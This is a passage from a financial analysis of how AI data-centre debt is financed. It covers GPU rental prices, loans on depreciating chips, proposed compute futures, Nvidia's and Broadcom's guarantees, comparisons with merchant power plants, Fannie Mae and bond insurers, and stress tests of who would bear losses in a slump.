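| H100, median on-demand price | October 2025 | About $2.00 |
| H100, median on-demand price | June 2026 | $2.70 |
| H100, neocloud transactions | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| H100, median advertised price | October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 |
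| B200, reported cloud prices | August 2026, as cited by Nvidia | $5.30–$7.05 |
| B200, implied price | November 28, 2026 | $9.52 |
| B300, implied price | November 28, 2026 | $10.85 |

The one-year H100 rent rose by 38 percent in five months, so a lender who had assumed that rents would fall every year would have been too pessimistic. November figures from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) suggest that the market tightened further. The B200's implied price was 35 percent above the top of the range Nvidia gave in August, although the two figures may measure different kinds of rental.

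These prices are weak evidence of what a chip will earn over its life. Nvidia gives no H100 rents from before October 2025, so its figures don't show how far rents had already fallen since the chip's launch in 2022. It gives no rent for the A100, so that chip's continued use doesn't prove that it earned back its price. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner judges an old chip by whether a customer will pay for it when the first contract ends, which depends on the chip's electricity use and the cost of moving work to another machine.

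Customers also paid these rents during a shortage, so it is hard to tell whether old chips are more durable than people thought or customers were taking whatever they could get.

Nvidia now releases faster chips almost every year, and each one limits what customers will pay for its predecessors:

highest rent for the old chip ≈ rent for the new chip × (work done by the old chip ÷ work done by the new chip)

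In the autumn figures above, a B200 rented for about three times as much as an H100. If a later chip did three times the work of a B200 and rented for the same $9.52, few customers would pay much more than $3.20 for a B200. The limit would be even lower for an owner with expensive electricity, because older chips use more power for the same work. But if demand grew fast enough to push the new chip's rent to $28, the B200 could keep its price. Rents for old chips therefore depend on how fast demand grows compared with chip performance.

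Falling token prices are a less direct warning. Tokens are the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token for access to their models. By September 2026, token prices for leading models had fallen by more than 50 percent from their June peak, partly because cheap open models had improved, according to 许. GPU rents rose over much of the same period. This is possible because a GPU's revenue also depends on how many tokens it produces:

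revenue per GPU-hour = price per token × tokens produced per hour

If the price of a token halves, a GPU needs to produce twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Better software and more efficient models can make up the difference for a while, as Nvidia argues. But these improvements also help the newest chips, so an old GPU can lose customers even if it produces more than it used to.

### A loan that outlasts the chips' value

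Suppose a neocloud buys $100 of GPUs and rents them out one year at a time. It borrows $75 for five years at 10 percent, the mid-2026 rate for a leading neocloud's unsecured debt. The GPUs earn $50 in rent in the first year and cost $10 a year to run. These are roughly the proportions for a $70,000 GPU that rents for $4 an hour.

If rents fell by 20 percent a year, six years of income would be worth about $98 to a buyer who wanted a 10 percent return, so the $100 price would be about right. The last column shows what the same buyer would pay for the remaining income if better chips arrived sooner than expected and rents fell by 30 percent a year.

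| Year | Rent | Cash after running costs | Loan payment due | Loan owed at year-end, if paid on time | GPU value at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $19.78 | $62.72 | $41.45 |
| 2 | $35.00 | $25.00 | $19.78 | $49.20 | $20.60 |
| 3 | $24.50 | $14.50 | $19.78 | $34.34 | $8.16 |
| 4 | $17.15 | $7.15 | $19.78 | $17.99 | $1.82 |
| 5 | $12.01 | $2.01 | $19.78 | $0 | $0 |

In the first year, the neocloud repays 16 percent of the loan while the GPUs lose 59 percent of their value. It makes its payments easily for two years, but in the third its cash falls $5.28 short. If it defaults at the start of that year, the lender is owed $49.20 and holds GPUs worth $20.60, so it loses 58 percent of the balance. The GPUs would still earn more than their running costs for three more years.

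The owners may do better than the lender. Over the first two years, the neocloud has $25.43 left after its loan payments. If it pays that out to the owners, they recover their $25 investment before the default.

Faster repayment would solve most of this problem. If the lender took all the cash each year, the debt would fall to $42.50 after one year, $21.75 after two, and about $1.50 after five. Few owners would agree, because they would receive nothing during that time. A five-year contract at a fixed $36 a year would also solve the problem, leaving $26 a year after running costs, enough to cover every payment 1.3 times. Short-lived chips can therefore support a loan if the loan is also short or someone else bears the risk of falling rents.

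### Price indices

A lender who relies on market rents needs to know what they are, but Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different prices for identical capacity without either knowing it.

Several companies now publish indices to fill this gap. SemiAnalysis, which sells such data, tracks private contracts ranging from on-demand rentals to five-year deals. Silicon Data publishes the H100 and B200 indices that CME chose for its futures. Ornn bases its index on completed spot transactions and claims to be the first to use only these, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*.

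The two October figures for the H100 come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was 29 percent higher than the transaction index. A bank that based a loan on advertised prices could badly overestimate a neocloud's income.

Cloud companies set their own advertised prices, so an index based on them can be manipulated. A company that would gain from a higher index could raise its listed price without renting out any GPUs at that price. This is one of the main concerns of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, according to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). An index of real transactions is harder to manipulate, but the largest deals are private and may never be included.

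### Compute futures

CME planned to launch two futures contracts on October 5, 2026, one for the H100 GPU and one for the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, so one contract represents a month's rent for one GPU. The two sides settle in cash according to Silicon Data's index, without delivering any computing. Traders can choose any month up to three years ahead.

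Suppose that a neocloud has 1,000 B200s to rent out in March and sells 1,000 March contracts at $9.00 an hour. The contracts then settle at $7.00:

gain on futures = (9.00 − 7.00) × 730 × 1,000 = $1.46 million

If its customers also pay $7.00, the neocloud collects $5.11 million in rent. With the gain, it has $6.57 million, what it would have earned at $9.00. Had the contracts settled at $11.00, it would have lost $1.46 million on them and collected $1.46 million more in rent than at $9.00. An AI developer that expects to rent GPUs in March could buy the contracts to fix its costs. Lenders might also sell futures, because falling rents reduce the value of their collateral.

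The hedge works only if the index follows the neocloud's own rents. If its customers pay $6.50 when the contracts settle at $7.00, it ends up $365,000 short. The gap can be much wider when the futures track a different chip from the one the neocloud rents out. In the week to November 28, the B200's implied price rose by about $0.43 an hour while the B300's fell by about $0.66. If B200 futures had moved with the B200's price, a neocloud using them to protect its B300 income would have lost money on both the futures and the rentals.

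Futures also can't protect the whole of a five-year loan. The longest contracts would run for three years, and the neocloud in the earlier example would still owe 46 percent of its loan at that point. To protect the rest, it would have to sell new futures later at whatever the market price was. And a neocloud whose GPUs sit idle earns no rent to add to its gain on the futures.

The trading entrepreneur Don Wilson argues that hedging tools would reduce the cost of capital for compute (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). This is plausible because lenders charge less when a borrower's income is more certain. Wilson also stands to gain if the contracts succeed, because he founded DRW, a trading firm that backs Silicon Data (CME Group, 2026).

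CME missed its October date for compute futures. The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). On October 23, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026). Without approval, the contracts had no trading volume at that point. In mid-November, the exchanges Nodal and Architect were also seeking approval for compute futures (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026).

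Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events, moved faster. In August, Duffy complained that the CFTC was taking a long time over CME's contract when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). But in September the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to withdraw its product over national security concerns (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*). Anyone building a public benchmark for compute may face similar objections.

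Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, has contracts on the average H200 rent in December 2026. Macro Markets, a site that lists them, shows total trading of about $1.8 million and a 52 percent chance that the rent will exceed $6.25 an hour. At that rate, $1.8 million would rent 33 GPUs for a year. The market can offer a rough forecast, but it is too small to hedge a cluster of 40,000 GPUs against changes in rent.

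The price is also puzzling because traders expect the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, to rent for more than twice the H100's October transaction price. Either rents have jumped since October or the contract uses a very different measure. A lender would need to know which before relying on the forecast.

### Why a GPU-hour is not a barrel

The main American oil contract specifies 1,000 barrels of light, low-sulfur crude for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. Other grades sell at a premium or discount that traders know well. Refiners usually care little who pumped the oil. An owner who dislikes today's price can store it.

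A GPU-hour has no comparable standard. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs on a fast network, so 10,000 GPUs spread across 50 cities are no substitute for 10,000 in one building. Reliability also matters because one failure can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips. Some customers must keep their data in a particular country. Rental prices for the same type of chip also vary with the length of the contract, which is why the data in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) separates spot rentals from one-year and two-year contracts.

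Nvidia calls its compute "fungible", meaning interchangeable, because the same software runs on its chips in every major cloud. That makes it fairly easy to find another use for a GPU, which helps a lender who has repossessed one. But two GPU-hours can still differ in value, and a futures contract needs units that are much closer to equal. The CFTC doubts that compute yet has the standardization or liquidity it normally expects of a commodity behind a futures market.

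Electricity has large futures markets even though it is hard to store, so the inability to save an unused GPU-hour for later need not prevent a futures market in compute. Electricity does have two advantages over compute. Generators in a region feed power into a shared grid, so a buyer need not care which plant produced it. In much of the United States, a grid operator also runs a central auction and publishes the prices. Compute buyers deal with separate companies, the largest of which can influence the market price.

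Kalshi has proposed separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 instead of one universal unit of compute, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*. Owners of each chip would get a better hedge, but separate contracts would split an already small market and lose their purpose as the chips aged. An H100 contract will probably matter little in ten years, while the oil contract from 1983 still trades.

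The CFTC may still decide that these problems are manageable. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, wants a compute derivatives market to support American competitiveness in AI, and that the agency had received more than 100 responses to its questions by late October. Standard contracts for oil and electricity also took time to develop.

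### The power plants that failed

The history of energy shows that benchmarks and futures are not enough. In the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and developers began to build "merchant" plants, which had few or no long-term contracts and sold their power at market prices. When prices rose sharply in 2000 and early 2001, especially in California, many developers and lenders concluded that the country needed far more plants. Developers added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity from 2000 to 2005.

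The plants generally worked as designed, but there were too many of them. Electricity prices did not keep up with the cost of gas, which more than doubled. A gas plant's income depends on the difference between the two, called the spark spread:

spark spread = electricity price − gas price × gas used per megawatt-hour

Suppose a power plant uses 7 million BTU of gas per megawatt-hour. With electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour and gas at $3 per million BTU, it earns $24 per megawatt-hour before other costs. If gas rises to $5 and electricity only to $47, it earns $12. Its revenue per megawatt-hour has risen, but it has half as much left to cover its other costs and pay its lenders.

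NRG Energy filed for bankruptcy in May 2003, and Mirant and PG&E's National Energy Group followed in July. Calpine, which owed about $22 billion, filed in December 2005. Lenders to National Energy Group ended up owning several nearly new power plants.

Most of the plants remained useful. Gas later became the largest source of American electricity, and in January 2025 Constellation Energy agreed to buy Calpine for about $26.6 billion, including its debt. Some of the original creditors had received shares in the reorganized companies. Because the plants lasted long enough for demand to catch up, creditors who kept their shares could recover part of their losses or even make a profit.

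GPUs lose value too quickly for lenders to wait that long. If rents collapsed in 2028 and didn't recover until 2035, chips bought in 2027 would be close to worthless by then. Lenders to a neocloud would therefore probably recover less than the power plant lenders did, unless the neocloud had already repaid most of its debt.

Most of CoreWeave's loans differ from merchant power loans because large customers have promised to pay for the capacity. Loans to a neocloud that rents to start-ups for a year at a time are much more like merchant power loans. SharonAI and Firmus plan to serve that kind of customer, but Nvidia's floor price gives their lenders a protection that lenders to merchant plants lacked. CoreWeave's August loan falls between these two kinds because it lasts longer than the customers' contracts.

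### Land and power, or chips

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns investors not to treat a rack of GPUs like a toll road. The firm thinks the asset worth financing is the whole system, including powered land, a grid connection, cooling, customer contracts and a competent operator.

The parts of AI infrastructure that most resemble energy infrastructure make up a small share of the cost. If the $11.1 trillion that SemiAnalysis forecasts were divided in the same proportions as the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, about $0.5 trillion would go to power infrastructure, $3.0 trillion to buildings and $7.6 trillion to equipment that may lose most of its value within five or six years.

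The grid connection is the part of a data center most like energy infrastructure, for the same reasons that it is the safest part of Hyperion's collateral. The buildings come next. A long lease to a strong tenant, such as Meta's lease at Hyperion if Meta renews it, resembles a traditional power purchase agreement more closely than any arrangement for GPUs does.

Even a good site depends on someone replacing its chips. If the 200-megawatt campus runs for 20 years and replaces its computing equipment every five, its owners and tenants will spend $22.4 billion on equipment at today's prices, compared with $2.6 billion on the building and power. A lender with a 20-year loan on the building is relying on a tenant to replace the equipment three times. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner therefore advises investors to look for projects that have already arranged financing for new hardware.

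For the chips, Nishball and colleagues' comparison with memory-chip makers is more useful than one with power plants. Memory-chip makers also own expensive equipment that ages quickly and sell into a market with volatile prices. But they usually borrow against the whole company, which may have cash and several generations of factories to support the debt. A new neocloud that borrows 75 percent of the cost of a single generation of GPUs has much less to support its debt.

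## What the deals share, and what a fall in demand would do

A neocloud with one generation of GPUs can't support much debt on its own, so lenders in each of the five arrangements rely, or would rely, on a promise from a stronger company.

### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who guarantees | What secures the debt | How long it lasts | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
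| CoreWeave's March 2026 loan | Meta, under a take-or-pay contract | Nobody | GPUs and Meta's contract | Until March 2032 | CoreWeave, which paid at least 10% of the equipment's cost |
| Hyperion | Meta, as tenant | Meta, for the first 16 years of operation | The campus and its leases | Bonds until 2049, first leases for four years | The owners (Blue Owl's funds and Meta), then Meta as guarantor |
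| SharonAI and Firmus | Cloud customers, or Nvidia at the floor price | Nvidia, through a minimum price | GPUs and Nvidia's promise | Usually six years | The neocloud's owners, then Nvidia |
| Anthropic's June 2026 chip lease | Anthropic | Broadcom, for the senior debt only | TPU racks and the lease | Five years | Apollo, then the junior lenders |
| Nvidia's financing platforms | AI labs, neoclouds and other businesses | Nvidia, in some deals, for up to 25% | Mainly chips | Not announced | Not announced |

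Lenders in the first four arrangements depend mostly on Meta, Nvidia and Broadcom. Meta's promise is probably the safest in an AI slump, because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and could still pay for computers it no longer wanted. Nvidia reported that 93 percent of its revenue came from data centers in the quarter that ended on October 25, and Broadcom also relies heavily on AI chips. Lenders to Nvidia's and Broadcom's customers therefore face wrong-way risk, the risk that the events that trigger claims on a guarantee also weaken the guarantor.

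The promises would come due at different times. If GPU rents fell by more than half in 2028 and stayed low, Nvidia would owe money to SharonAI and Firmus within about a year, as their customers' short rentals ended. Meta would keep paying CoreWeave's vehicle until its contracts ran out. Broadcom would owe nothing unless Anthropic defaulted, and payments to Hyperion's bondholders would not be at risk until 2033, when Meta can first leave. But if AI labs lost revenue when rents fell, Anthropic might default, and Broadcom would have to pay in the same year as Nvidia.

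Lenders can lose money even while demand grows, if the supply of chips grows faster. Brown reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that AI infrastructure must bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, roughly 9 percent of American GDP, to earn a 10 percent return. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to end in oversupply and falling prices, as real estate booms usually do.

The newsletter Fintech Brainfood makes a similar point using the American mortgages of 2006 that charged a low rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers planned to refinance before the rate rose, which they could do only while house prices rose quickly. The first defaults came when price growth slowed from about 15 percent a year to 8 percent. By the newsletter's figures, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 51 percent a month in May 2026 to about 8 percent in July. Even at 8 percent a month,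 revenue would reach two and a half times its starting level in a year, but a lab that had signed leases expecting much faster growth could still run short of cash.

### Nvidia as a central bank

Nishball and colleagues call Nvidia the "Central Bank of AI". In a banking panic, a central bank lends to sound banks that can't borrow elsewhere. Depositors who expect this have less reason to withdraw their money, so the promise can calm a panic before the central bank lends much. Nvidia's guarantees could work similarly. If lenders trust the floor price, they finance the cluster, the neocloud finds customers and Nvidia never has to pay.

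SharonAI's agreement gives a sense of what it would cost Nvidia to keep this promise. Suppose that all 40,000 GPUs could be rented for only $1.50 an hour, against an average floor of $2.33. Nvidia would have to buy the capacity at the floor price and resell it at a loss:

yearly loss = (2.33 − 1.50) × 40,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ $291 million

Nvidia earned that much operating profit about every eight hours in its latest quarter, but the money would matter far more to SharonAI's lenders. On the terms in the earlier example, a loan of about $2.1 billion for a cluster of this size would require payments averaging about $421 million a year.

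| | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $526 million | $816 million |
| Cash after running costs of $280 million | $246 million | $536 million |
| Average loan payment | $421 million | $421 million |
| Cash left over | −$175 million | $115 million |

Nvidia would keep a $2.1 billion loan out of default by paying $291 million a year. This would also prevent a forced sale of 40,000 GPUs, which could push down resale prices for other lenders.

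The guarantee would protect SharonAI's income, but other owners of the same chips would still get $1.50 an hour. To support market rents, Nvidia would have to buy the capacity and leave it idle or use it for its own research. That would cost the full $816 million a year, almost three times as much as the guarantee.

CoreWeave's experience also suggests that Nvidia's support has limited reach. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose sharply in autumn 2026 despite the $500 billion financing plan and Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. That promise was small next to CoreWeave's total debt, and it didn't address late construction or the principal due in 2027.

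Nvidia also lacks a central bank's main power, which is to create the money it lends, so it has to earn, borrow or raise every dollar it pays out. A central bank usually gets its emergency loans back, but Nvidia can't recover the difference between the floor price and a lower market rent.

A central bank also has a public duty to keep the financial system working, whereas Nvidia's managers answer to its shareholders. The National's *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the August platforms aim to bring in outside money "while maintaining disciplined risk exposure". That aim is sensible for a company, but in a panic a central bank has to take more risk just as private lenders are taking less.

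Nvidia's willingness to help can also change with its managers. Less than a week after Huang resigned, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies to help. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) cites reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's deals and had cut the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus from $250 billion to $105 billion. Kress said the policy had not changed.

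A new chief executive can't withdraw guarantees Nvidia has already signed. But in a slump, neoclouds would need new guarantees to refinance expiring loans, and Nvidia could refuse to give them. In October, Nvidia was still considering a large guarantee for Nscale, a neocloud building in West Virginia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale's Anthropic Center* (2026) reports that Nscale had disclosed that it lacked binding financing for infrastructure it needed to fulfill its Anthropic contracts.

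Nvidia has one tool that no central bank has. It could ship fewer new chips, or release new generations less often, which would help keep up rental prices for older chips. But it would give up sales during a slump, and customers could turn to Google or AMD.

### Fannie Mae and the bond insurers

Fannie Mae may be a closer match. It buys home loans that meet its standards, packages them into securities and guarantees the payments to investors. Fintech Brainfood cites the financial writer Marc Rubinstein, who argues that Nvidia now does three similar jobs for compute. Its chips and software set the standard for what lenders will finance, its resale guarantees make it a buyer of last resort, and its credit helps private funds treat GPU loans as investment-grade.

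Comparing Nvidia to Fannie Mae exaggerates how much Nvidia covers. Fannie Mae guarantees all the principal and interest on its securities. Nvidia's revenue guarantee covers only a minimum price, and it offers resale support in only some platform deals. Fannie Mae also spreads its risk over millions of households, while a handful of labs and cloud companies account for much of the demand for GPUs.

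Unlike Fannie Mae, Nvidia makes the collateral. As Fintech Brainfood puts it, "Fannie didn't build houses." When Nvidia releases a better chip, it lowers the value of the chips it has guaranteed. Its high gross margin also gives it a much larger cushion than a mortgage guarantor gets from its fees. But investors in Fannie Mae's securities believed the government would step in, and nobody has made a comparable promise to Nvidia's lenders. The government did step in during 2008, and the Treasury eventually put roughly $190 billion into Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac.

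Mortgage securities also come with rules that may not apply to data center debt. After 2008, American regulators required issuers of asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk. According to Fintech Brainfood, the Securities and Exchange Commission has decided that a large share of data center bonds aren't asset-backed securities, so their issuers don't have to keep any.

In Chicago Booth, Hepp compares Broadcom with the bond insurers of 2008. Those companies had built a safe business insuring the bonds of American cities, then began to insure mortgage securities. When house prices fell, claims rose and the insurers' finances weakened at the same time. Hepp argues that Broadcom's guarantee has the same flaw, because Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for Broadcom's chips is falling.

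The comparison with bond insurers fits the timing of the risk better than its size. The largest insurers had guaranteed roughly $100 of debt for every dollar of their own capital, and they had no other large business to draw on. Nvidia could owe $118 billion under the guarantees in its latest quarterly filing, a little less than two quarters of its net income. Broadcom's two Anthropic guarantees total up to about $72 billion, almost seven quarters of its operating cash flow at the pace of early 2026. Broadcom is therefore more stretched than Nvidia, and the $370 billion that Bank of America thinks it could owe by 2029 would bring it closer to the insurers' position.

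The bond insurers' history also suggests that lenders could suffer before a guarantor misses a payment. MBIA and Ambac, the two largest insurers, lost their top credit ratings in June 2008. The bonds they had insured lost those ratings too, unless the issuer had a strong rating of its own. Many of the issuers were still paying on time. If S&P downgraded Nvidia from AA, lenders to neoclouds with Nvidia guarantees would hold riskier loans that same day, and some might have to set aside more capital.

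### How much Nvidia could pay

Estimates of Nvidia's exposure vary with what they count. BloombergNEF, an energy research group owned by Bloomberg, found at least $198 billion of direct credit support for data center developers (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Has Put $198 Billion Behind the AI Data-Center Boom*). That is $80 billion more than the guarantees in Nvidia's filing. Part of the gap may come from promises to buy capacity, like those to CoreWeave and SharonAI, which a company might report as purchase commitments rather than guarantees. Faisal also puts Nvidia's total commitments to back its customers at $164.5 billion. None of these figures seems to include the full amount that Nvidia might still promise through the platforms.

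The largest guarantee, for OpenAI's Ohio campus, takes effect in stages as the data centers become ready for service. It can't cost Nvidia anything until the first is ready, which is expected in fiscal 2029 (starting in early 2028). Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that the exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which would add about $94 billion at the same cost per gigawatt.

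These conditions protect Nvidia better than they protect the market. Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once the project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are in place. If demand fell and work stopped while the campus was half built, Nvidia might owe nothing, and the lenders would have to recover what they could from the unfinished site.

Nvidia could raise a lot of money if it had to. In the latest quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and it could stop the buybacks at any time. In June 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds with maturities of two to 30 years, its first bond sale in five years. Investors placed about $85 billion of orders, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, so Nvidia could probably have borrowed more. Borrowing would be harder in a slump, when bond buyers would worry about its chip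 sales.

A slump in AI demand would probably also reduce Nvidia's savings. In April 2026, the company had $80.5 billion in cash and short-term investments, with $50.3 billion in cash and debt securities and $30.2 billion in shares, up from $12.9 billion in shares three months earlier (Nvidia). Much of the $30.2 billion is probably in AI companies, whose shares would fall in the same slump.

Nvidia has committed much more money to suppliers than to neoclouds. It has agreed to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is about 13 times the cost of everything Nvidia sold in the latest quarter. Nvidia would need much of the material if its sales kept growing. But if demand fell suddenly, it would owe suppliers for parts it couldn't sell while also paying neoclouds for capacity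 they couldn't rent out, though some suppliers would probably renegotiate.

The customers most likely to lose access to credit are also a growing part of Nvidia's business. Its sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, or 41 percent of its revenue. The rest of its data center sales went to hyperscalers.

If rents fell to $1.50 an hour, Nvidia would lose about $7,270 a year on each GPU guaranteed at SharonAI's floor. If Firmus had the same floor, the two companies' 210,000 GPUs would cost Nvidia about $1.5 billion a year, which it could easily afford.

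Suppose Nvidia had guaranteed enough GPUs to support $1 trillion of loans, about a seventh of SemiAnalysis's debt forecast. At the earlier loan size of $53,100 per GPU, that would be about 18.8 million GPUs, and the yearly loss would be about $137 billion.

| Fall in Nvidia's revenue | Yearly operating profit before guarantee losses | Profit after losses on $1 trillion of guaranteed loans |
|---|---|---|
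| None | $310 billion | $173 billion |
| 25% | $223 billion | $86 billion |
| 50% | $136 billion | About zero |
| 75% | $50 billion | −$87 billion |

The table starts from the latest quarter's pace and holds Nvidia's gross margin and overheads constant. These assumptions are generous, because Nvidia expects its margin to slip to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter and would have to cut prices in a slump. It would also be reselling so much capacity that rents would fall further. Each extra 10 cents off the hourly rent would cost it about $16 billion a year.

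Nvidia appears able to afford the guarantees at their current size. Even if its revenue halved, it could cover the maximum of $118 billion with about a year's operating profit, before tax and what it owes suppliers. So it can rescue one or several neoclouds while the rest of its business is healthy. It could not rescue a market of several trillion dollars if the borrowers all got into trouble together.

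### The sell-off of July 2026

The bond market had a small test of this kind in July 2026, when demand for the hyperscalers' bonds had already weakened. By July 7, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had raised $194 billion of debt in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Stratechery. Investors' orders, which in February were five times the amount on offer, had fallen to less than twice the amount. Of the bonds issued that year, 86 percent traded at higher yields than when they were sold. Some of the increase in yields probably came from rising yields on government bonds, which affect every borrower.

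Two events that month made investors less sure about future demand. A Chinese lab released a free model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones, and American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Hepp thinks either event could weaken demand for paid AI computing. The same month, the extra yield on AI debt swung and some companies postponed bond sales.

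Investors also wanted their money back from some private credit funds. Over the July 4 weekend, Blue Owl, whose funds own most of Hyperion, limited withdrawals from several flagship funds holding roughly $14 billion. Funds limit withdrawals to avoid selling loans cheaply, and doing so doesn't mean they are insolvent. AI loans may not have been the cause, because investors were also worried about private credit's loans to software companies, which exceeded $500 billion at the end of 2025.

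The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about $215,000 a year for each $10 million, or 2.15 percent. If investors expected to lose 60 percent in a default, that price would imply about a 3.6 percent chance of default each year. Investors' actual estimate is probably lower because, according to Barclays, traders buy this insurance to bet against AI borrowing as a whole.

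Lenders did come back, but on terms that were better for them. CoreWeave borrowed against three-year contracts in August, and in October banks agreed to finance Anthropic's next chips after Broadcom raised the interest rates. This supports Bank of America's view, as 许 describes it, that higher borrowing costs restrain the buildout before it becomes excessive. But large customers were still paying for their computing in July, so the episode tested investors' confidence much more than borrowers' ability to repay.

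Nvidia announced its platforms and its Ohio guarantee in August, soon after the sell-off, when a central bank would also have stepped in. But it is hard to credit Nvidia with the recovery, because the platforms were only statements of intent and the guarantee won't take effect for years.

### Who would bear the losses

Hepp tried to work out how much AI debt already exists and who holds it:

| Type of debt | Approximate amount |
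|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Specialist computing companies' loans against GPUs and other assets | $35 billion |
| Total | $1,065 billion |

The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate. The total excludes leases that have not started, and Hepp considers suppliers' guarantees too poorly disclosed to measure. The $35 billion already looks low, because CoreWeave's vehicles alone owed $17.6 billion in September.

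Hepp then asked what a severe fall in confidence would do to this debt. The stress test assumes that AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value, which Hepp presents as an illustration rather than a forecast. Credit losses would be about $60 billion to $140 billion, or around 1 percent of what shareholders would lose.

Lenders lose so much less because a company can keep paying its debts after its share price collapses. For the strongest companies, Hepp mainly expects bond prices to fall, and investors who hold their bonds until the company repays them would lose nothing. The damage would start with weaker borrowers. A lender might demand early repayment after the collateral lost value, or a project might lose its tenant just when it had to refinance.

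If no hyperscaler defaulted, all of the losses would come from the other $545 billion of debt and would equal 11 to 26 percent of it. If lenders recovered half of what they were owed in each default, borrowers would have to default on $120 billion to $280 billion to cause those losses. The upper figure is about half of all AI debt outside the hyperscalers, so the test is fairly severe.

Hepp expects private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds to take the first losses, because they hold most of the junior debt. These funds invest money for pension plans and endowments, which would bear the losses. Individuals who own shares in publicly traded lending funds would also lose money, as would insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks tend to hold senior debt. Traditional insurers and pension funds that own senior securities would probably lose less, though the market value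 of their holdings could fall a lot.

An institution can be more exposed to AI than it realizes. A pension plan might own Meta shares, Hyperion bonds and a stake in a fund that lends to CoreWeave, and count them as shares, infrastructure and private credit, even though all three depend partly on Meta and on demand for AI. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), adds that long-term contracts can make this dependence self-reinforcing. A contract raises the value of the company that will be paid under it, which lets the company borrow and build more. If investors start to doubt the contracts, the company is worth less and can borrow less, even if no customer has missed a payment.

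Thompson sees a precedent in the banker Jay Cooke, who sold bonds in the 1870s to pay for the Northern Pacific Railway. When other financiers weren't interested, Cooke sold the bonds to ordinary savers and used his bank's deposits to fund the railway between bond sales. Buyers ran out in September 1873, the bank failed and a financial panic followed. The railway eventually finished its line. Thompson worries that AI companies have used up other sources of money and are now turning to insurers and pension funds in much the same way.

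AI lenders are less likely to fail as suddenly as Cooke's bank did. Cooke's depositors could demand their money at any time, whereas investors in most private credit funds have to wait years. Hepp therefore expects losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations of private loans. That makes a panic less likely, but it also makes it harder for regulators and investors to see how large the losses are. Some funds do let investors ask for their money early, including at Blue Owl, which has limited withdrawals.

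### Debt due before 2030, and a $7 trillion market

Many borrowers will have to refinance soon. According to Faisal, BloombergNEF studied more than 2,000 transactions by the 125 largest data center developers. The developers raised about $1.8 trillion from 2020 through the first half of 2026, nearly half of it from the third quarter of 2025 onward. At least $1 trillion of the debt comes due within five years, with especially steep increases by 2030 for neoclouds and companies that rent out data center space.

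This is hard to reconcile with Hepp's map. Nearly half of Hepp's $1,065 billion is hyperscaler bonds, and most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years. If BloombergNEF is right that $1 trillion falls due in that time, total AI debt must be well above Hepp's figure, unless BloombergNEF counts many ordinary data centers. Hepp's loss estimate would then also be too low.

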